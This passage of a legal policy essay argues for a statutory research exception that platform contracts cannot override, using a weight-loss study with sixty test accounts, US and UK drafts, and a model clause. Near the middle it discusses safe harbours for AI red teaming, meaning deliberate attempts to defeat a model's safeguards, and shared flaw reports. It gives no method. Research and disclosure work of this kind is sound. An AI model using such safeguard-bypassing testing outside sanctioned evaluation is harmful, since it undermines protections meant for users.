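Legislators can require researchers to disclose their funding and use the data only for research, as the DSA already does. Someone posing as a researcher would fail those conditions, and the company could then enforce its contract. Samuelson and Scotchmer point out that rules based on purpose can be hard to apply, because people often have more than one purpose and it may take a lawsuit to find out. A professor who studies recommendation algorithms and advises a start-up on the side would be a hard case, but such cases don't make honest research any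 more harmful.

#### Weaker incentives to invest

If researchers could reveal how a recommendation algorithm works, companies might invest less in improving it. This would be a decisive objection to limiting freedom of contract if ordinary audits let rivals copy the product.

Samuelson and Scotchmer explain that reverse engineering usually takes rivals enough time and money that the inventor can earn back its investment before they catch up. The law has more reason to step in when copying becomes cheap and quick. Boat builders, for example, could use a finished hull to make a mould for identical hulls, and some American states banned the practice.

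They also note that much of the knowledge needed to make a manufactured product stays in the factory, whereas a customer who gets a film or a program receives far more of it. But they were writing about software that customers received as a copy. A recommender that runs on a company's servers is more like a manufactured product, because users see the chosen videos but not the code, model or data behind them. An ordinary audit therefore reveals little that a rival could copy.

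In one respect, companies have a stronger case for restricting academics than for restricting rivals. Academics publish their results for everyone to use, whereas a rival normally keeps what it learns secret, so the next rival has to repeat the work. The EU's software rules deal with a similar problem by restricting what people may do with information from decompilation. A precise reconstruction of a ranking system could justify a comparable restriction. Large published collections of an AI assistant's answers may also need one, because a competitor could use them to train its own model.

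Samuelson and Scotchmer conclude that, where lawmakers have designed intellectual property rules well, there is no intrinsic reason to let companies contract around them. But they warn that companies may respond to limits on such contracts by making products harder to study, which they consider socially wasteful. A platform that can't enforce its scraping ban, for example, may spend more on blocking software. That would reduce the benefit of a limit, though the platform already has the same reason to block scrapers whose operators it can't identify or sue.

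#### Whether statutory access is enough

Companies can argue that researchers no longer need to scrape, since the DSA entitles them to data through official channels. Data obtained this way can pose less risk to users, because a company can supply totals instead of individual posts. Bodo and colleagues suggest that researchers should prefer the less invasive of two methods. This would often be an official channel.

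If those channels were complete, prompt and open to independent checks, the objection would defeat most of the case for scraping. They currently aren't, because research APIs have gaps and no application for internal data had succeeded by mid-September 2026. The DSA's access rules also exclude smaller services and research unrelated to systemic risks.

A compromise would allow scraping only when it is necessary. Samuelson and Scotchmer warn that a similar rule for reverse engineering could be a "trap for the unwary". The company and the researcher may disagree about whether the data the company offers is sufficient, and a researcher who guesses wrong becomes liable. They add that such a rule is largely superfluous, because few people would take a product apart if they could get the same information more cheaply. The same is true of scraping. Scrapers break whenever a site changes its design,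 so good official data would reduce scraping without a ban.

### Which promises should bind the weight-loss team

To register its sixty accounts, the team accepted terms that forbid automated collection and false details. Suppose the terms also forbid reverse engineering. The arguments for limiting freedom of contract don't apply equally to these three promises.

The case for overriding the ban on automated collection is strong. The ban mostly harms parents and regulators, nobody negotiated it, and EU law already overrides similar bans for text mining. The team can answer the main objections by running its software no faster than a person would watch, removing the names of people who posted videos, and keeping its recordings secure.

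The promise to give a true age is harder to set aside. Without invented ages, the team can't isolate the effect of registered age, so the public learns less here too. But the rule helps protect teenagers from adults who pretend to be their age, and a right to mine text has little in common with a right to deceive. An exception would be easier to defend if the accounts only watched videos and never contacted anyone.

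The case for overriding contractual bans on reverse engineering depends largely on what the researchers want to publish. Parents could use a finding that registered gender affects how many dieting videos an account receives, while a competitor would gain little from it. Publishing the exact weight of every ranking signal would add hardly anything useful for parents but would be valuable to spammers and rivals.

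## Writing a research exception that contracts cannot remove

A law that voided every restriction on research would go too far, because the three promises the weight-loss team made deserve different treatment. Anyone drafting a narrower exception has to decide who may use it, which methods and services it covers, what safeguards apply, whether researchers must ask first, which legal claims it blocks and who enforces it. Article 40(12) of the DSA answers some of these questions, but only for very large platforms and systemic risks, and it doesn't specify what happens to a conflicting contract term.

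### Existing models and their status

In January 2022 the Knight First Amendment Institute published a draft US statute in *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*. A safe harbour is a rule or promise that shields researchers from liability if they meet stated conditions. Congress has not enacted the draft, but three senators copied it almost word for word into an early version of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act (PATA).

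Senators Chris Coons and Bill Cassidy introduced the current version, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2025), on 1 December 2025, and it went to the Senate's commerce committee. A summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, lists no votes on it. The bill would give approved researchers access to internal data. It would also protect people who automatically collect public information if they follow privacy safeguards, according to the Office of Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). Coons also drafted a stand-alone safe harbour as a 2025 amendment to a child-protection bill. The U.S. Senate's text of the amendment defines its terms more fully than the Knight draft does.

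The UK has a statute but has been slow to use it. Section 125 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 20 August 2025, lets a minister make regulations requiring online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026) records that on 30 March 2026 the government told Parliament it had not yet published a consultation on such regulations. In September, Smart Data Research UK's *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (2026) still described the Act as a foundation for future reforms.

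Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary version for AI systems in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith testers or suspend their accounts. The promise would cover red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

| Choice | Knight draft | US Senate texts | UK power | AI evaluation proposal |
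|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Anyone with a qualifying project | Journalists and researchers for public data; US universities and non-profits for internal data | Independent researchers, whom regulations can define more narrowly | Good-faith researchers |
| Methods | Scraping, data donation, test accounts | Automated collection, plug-ins, test accounts; requests for internal data | Requests for information | Testing a model, including attempts to defeat its safeguards |
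| Services | Platforms where users interact publicly | Platforms for user content; PATA applies from 50 million monthly US users | Services regulated under the Online Safety Act | AI systems whose developers make the promise |
| Main safeguards | Privacy measures, no heavy load on the service, no data for government bodies | Privacy measures, use only to inform the public | Data protection law, plus whatever regulations add | Rules for disclosing flaws responsibly |
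| Permission first | No | Only for internal data | Probably, through applications | Not for legal protection; perhaps for account protection |
| Claims barred | All civil claims and criminal liability for collecting data | The platform's own claims for collecting public data | None | The company's own lawsuits |
| Who enforces it | Courts, under rules from the FTC | Courts for public data; the FTC for internal data | Ofcom or another body | The company itself |
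| Status | Draft | Bill referred to committee; separate amendment drafted | In force, but dependent on regulations | Voluntary |

### Protecting people or projects

The Knight draft protects any project that meets its conditions, whoever runs it. The Institute argues that people without formal credentials do much useful research, that "journalist" is hard to define, and that letting a platform or government decide who qualifies for protection would defeat its purpose.

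One of its examples is a tool that journalists at Gizmodo, a technology news site, used to study how Facebook recommends friends. They found that Facebook had recommended sex workers to their clients, even though the workers had carefully kept their two identities apart. The tool left all data on users' computers unless they chose to share it, but Facebook still wrote to Gizmodo that the tool broke its terms. An exception only for universities wouldn't have covered that investigation.

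Coons's amendment defines journalism by what people do. It bars the Commerce Department, which would write the detailed rules, from defining the word further, so a later government couldn't use those rules to exclude reporters it disliked.

Under the UK statute, research is independent if nobody carries it out on behalf of a provider of a regulated service. This excludes a rival social network, but a data broker or diet-pill maker that runs no regulated service would qualify. Regulations can narrow the group of eligible researchers and will probably have to.

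### Which services and methods to include

Both American safe harbours define a platform by the content or interactions of its users. That leaves out an AI assistant that answers one person at a time, a program that ranks job applicants, and an airline reservation system like SABRE. A definition based on what the system does, such as selecting, ranking or generating what people see, would cover them all.

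Wide definitions attract objections. Project DISCO's *Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* calls the scope of "online safety matters" under the UK power potentially very broad. Preparing data can be expensive for a small company, so a size threshold makes sense for a duty to do so. A rule that only stops a company from suing costs it much less, and can sensibly apply to smaller services if researchers limit the load on their servers.

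Coons's amendment is the most useful model for research methods. It expressly allows accounts designed to observe what a platform recommends to minors. It treats posts as public even if people must log in to see them, and it also counts posts that the platform recommends to a particular account as public. Posts stay private if their author has restricted them to a specific audience, but an audience limited only by age or country doesn't count as specific. The DSA leaves open most of these questions about feeds and accounts that give a false age.

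The UK power covers only information that companies hand over. Niva Elkin-Koren, writing for Verfassungsblog, distinguishes the American "shield" against liability from the European "sword", a right to demand data. Section 125 provides only the sword, because nothing in it stops a platform from suing a scraper. The taskforce recommended clearer guidance on scraping, which might reassure an ethics board but can't void a contract. Boutopoulou says a statutory safe harbour could follow in the medium term.

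### Asking first, or proving it later

Under the Knight draft, researchers decide for themselves whether their project qualifies and have to prove it in court if the platform sues. This avoids delay but leaves them with much of the old uncertainty, since a judge might find years later that their privacy measures fell short. The draft also leaves several key definitions to the FTC, so researchers would struggle to rely on the law until the agency had written its rules. Coons's amendment puts most of the definitions in the statute itself.

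Prior approval gives researchers more certainty, but it can also give agencies control over their work. Under an earlier, 2023 version of the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*, the National Science Foundation would have judged the scientific merit of requests for internal data. The FTC would have set the safeguards and reviewed every analysis before publication to check that it exposed no personal information or trade secrets. Nobody could have challenged an approval decision in court. Such a review may be tolerable for confidential records, but it would be excessive for a count of videos that any user can see.

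A law could combine the two approaches by protecting qualifying projects automatically and letting anyone who wants certainty ask a regulator to confirm that their project qualifies.

To prevent surveillance, the Knight draft withdraws protection from researchers who give the information they collect to a government body. This would work badly in Europe, where the weight-loss team would lose its protection by sending its recordings to the European Commission. The three senators who adopted the draft left this condition out. Coons's amendment instead stops public authorities from forcing researchers to reveal information about an individual for an investigation of that person, which addresses the danger of surveillance more precisely.

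### Which claims to block

The Knight draft bars every civil claim and all criminal liability for collecting the covered information. Read literally, it would also stop users from suing researchers who collected their posts, as long as the researchers had taken reasonable privacy measures. Coons's amendment blocks only claims by the platform or its owner, so users and video creators can still sue. That fits the case for an exception better, because the problem comes from the platform's contract.

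An American safe harbour must also address computer-misuse law. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court expressly left open whether limits on access can come from a contract as well as from technology. The amendment removes that doubt by specifying that data collection that meets its conditions is not, by itself, unauthorised access.

Both texts protect people "for collecting" information and don't mention publishing it. A company that couldn't sue over the scraping might sue over the paper instead, citing a trade secret or a term like X's ban on publishing findings about content that breaks its rules. A court might infer that both texts also protect publication, since they require the project to inform the public. But X has already sued researchers in Ireland over their reporting, as Daphne Keller notes on Verfassungsblog, so the risk is real. Adding a phrase that covers publication would remove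 the doubt.

Neither text protects researchers' accounts. When the NYU team lost its accounts, it also lost access to CrowdTangle and to Facebook's official advertising data. The Knight draft would let platforms build new technical barriers, but it would protect researchers who got past them.

### What voluntary promises can do

Longpre and colleagues take account suspensions more seriously because a suspension can end an AI evaluation at once. A tester who asks an assistant for dangerous instructions looks the same as someone who wants to use them. They therefore suggest that companies let an outside body, such as a university, vet researchers for protected accounts, or at least explain suspensions and offer an appeal. They report that OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include some safety research after seeing an early draft of the paper.

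In a second paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues proposed standardised flaw reports, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared centre that passes reports on to other affected developers. The shared centre matters because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on others.

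This system suits flaws that a company can fix before attackers learn of them, but it is less suited to the weight-loss study. If a platform recommends more dieting videos to girls, parents gain nothing from a confidential repair period, and a duty to report to the company first could delay publication.

Voluntary promises also depend on companies wanting to make them. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to add a safe harbour for journalists and researchers to its terms. Facebook considered the request for months, then refused, saying it could not distinguish good-faith from bad-faith uses of the same tools. The Institute replied that the law draws such distinctions elsewhere, for example when it lets medical researchers use health records.

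Facebook had a point about detection, but a company decides whether to sue much later, when it usually knows who ran the scraper and why. It could therefore promise not to sue honest researchers and still block suspicious traffic. Such a promise would be weaker than a statute, because the company could withdraw it for future studies, and it wouldn't bind prosecutors or anyone else with a claim.

### Two smaller repairs in EU law

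Legislators could help researchers without writing a new exception, for example by adding scientific research to Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, next to freedom of expression. Academics can already rely on the existing exceptions, so the main gain would be clarity. A university lawyer could cite the word "research" instead of building an argument from the Charter.

A company that takes apart a rival's product is also doing research, so the exception should apply only to work published for the public's benefit. Legislators should also amend Article 3 to state that a ban on reverse engineering in standard terms does not create a valid duty to refrain from learning a secret.

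Legislators could also amend the annex to the Unfair Contract Terms Directive, which lists terms that courts may regard as unfair. They could add terms that forbid consumers to record what a service shows them or to share those records with researchers. Volunteers who donate data would benefit most. If a court held that the ban didn't bind a volunteer, the company could hardly accuse the researcher who supplied the plug-in of helping to break it. Consumer organisations could ask a court to stop a company from using such a term before anyone had been sued.

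But the annex is only indicative, so a court could still find a listed term fair. The directive also protects only consumers, so the fix would not cover the sixty test accounts. The two changes are worth making because they are small and carry little risk, but a professional researcher could still face an ordinary contract claim.

### A model clause

The following clause takes its project-based approach from the Knight draft and its treatment of test accounts and third parties from Coons's amendment. It also covers publication and account closures. In the EU it would belong in a regulation, which applies directly in every member state.

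1. **Right to study.** Anyone may study how a digital service selects, ranks, recommends, removes or generates what it shows people.
2. **Methods.** They may use software to record what the service shows to them or to volunteers who agree. They may test how it responds and open test accounts with invented details. Test accounts may not contact other users, impersonate a real person or rely on forged documents.
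3. **Conditions.** Before collecting data, they must write down the purpose, methods and funders of the study. They must collect only the personal data they need, keep it secure and avoid slowing the service noticeably. They must intend to publish the findings or report them to a regulator. They may not take money for the study from a competitor of the service, or give a competitor early access to the data or findings.
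4. **Permission.** They need not ask the company. They may ask the regulator to confirm that the study meets the conditions, and the regulator must answer within 20 working days.
5. **Effect.** The company may not enforce a contract term against research that this clause allows, or against its publication. It may not bring a claim based on trade secrets, copyright, database rights or unauthorised access, or close an account because of the research. Such research is not a computer-misuse offence. No choice of law in the contract changes this.
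6. **Limits.** The clause does not allow anyone to read private messages, get past a password or paywall, or publish details precise enough to reproduce the system. It does not affect the rights of users or other third parties, or a confidentiality agreement that the parties negotiated individually.
7. **Enforcement.** The regulator may fine a company that keeps a contrary term in its contract or threatens people it knows to be protected.

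The sentence on choice of law would bind courts in the EU, but a Texas court could still apply Texas law. A European university that lost there would have to rely on courts in its own country refusing to enforce the judgment.

### Testing the clause on three cases

#### The sixty test accounts

The weight-loss team qualifies for the exception if it writes its protocol first. It may invent ages and genders for its accounts, because they only watch videos, and it may publish the percentages for each group. The company couldn't enforce its ban on false details or sue over a trade secret.

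The clause doesn't protect the team enough from suspensions. A platform's software may remove forty accounts before anyone at the company knows who owns them, which wouldn't count as closing them because of the research. Even if the company restored them a week later, the gap in their viewing histories would spoil the comparison. If the platform starts to demand identity cards, the team can't open accounts for invented 16-year-olds, since the clause rightly forbids forged documents. Requiring the company to supply test accounts would solve that problem, but the company would then know which accounts to treat well, so data donation might be the only method left.

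The clause may also protect people who are not doing research. An adult who wants to watch teenagers' videos for other reasons could write a two-page protocol and claim to be a researcher. The ban on contact limits the harm, and anyone who lied about their purpose would lose the protection, but the regulator would probably learn of the case only after a complaint.

#### An unaffiliated journalist

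A freelance reporter might open ten accounts on a small dating app to check a rumour that it hides the profiles of users over 50. The DSA's access rules don't apply to a service that small, and the reporter isn't a research organisation under the Copyright Directive. The model clause covers the project because it doesn't require the researcher to hold a university post or the platform to be large.

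The clause fits less well in practice. Reporters often record something odd before they know they have a story, and the clause wouldn't protect recordings made before the protocol is written. Allowing a week after the first recording to write the protocol would fix this. Test profiles on a dating app also mislead real people who see them, even if the reporter never sends a message. The clause bans only contact, so it should also require reasonable measures to avoid misleading users, as the American drafts do. The reporter could hide the test profiles from other users where the app allows it.

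The clause wouldn't protect the same reporter if she or he collected oil companies' posts about climate change, because that project studies the posts themselves, not how a service selects them. The Knight draft would cover the project as a matter of public concern. That wider purpose would protect much more journalism, but it would also protect the mass collection of posts from people who have nothing to do with any algorithm. A drafter could reasonably choose either purpose, though the arguments about hidden algorithms support only the narrower one.

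#### A competitor with an academic partner

A rival video app pays a university laboratory €300,000 to estimate how the platform weighs watch time, and asks to see the results six months before publication. Both the funding and the request for early access breach the condition on competitors, so the platform can enforce its terms.

If the rival instead gives the money to the university's general computer science fund, and the department then pays for the study, the study still qualifies under the clause because nobody has taken a competitor's money "for the study". But excluding every university that takes money from a competitor would shut out too many researchers. Google owns YouTube, which competes with TikTok, so a Google grant to one professor could disqualify an unrelated colleague who studies TikTok.

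A better rule would deny the exception to research whose funding gives a competitor any influence over the topic, methods or timing, and would require researchers to disclose other recent gifts from competitors to their department. A platform would still have trouble discovering a secret arrangement, so a false statement about funding should void the protection back to the first day of the study, exposing the laboratory to a claim for everything it had collected.

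The rival can also read the published paper. The limit on reproducible details is meant to stop it from using the paper to copy the ranking system, but "precise enough to reproduce the system" is vague. A paper could safely include an estimate that watch time counts about twice as much as a like, but not a full table of weights. For details between those two, a court or regulator would have to ask how much of the system a competent engineer could build from the paper.
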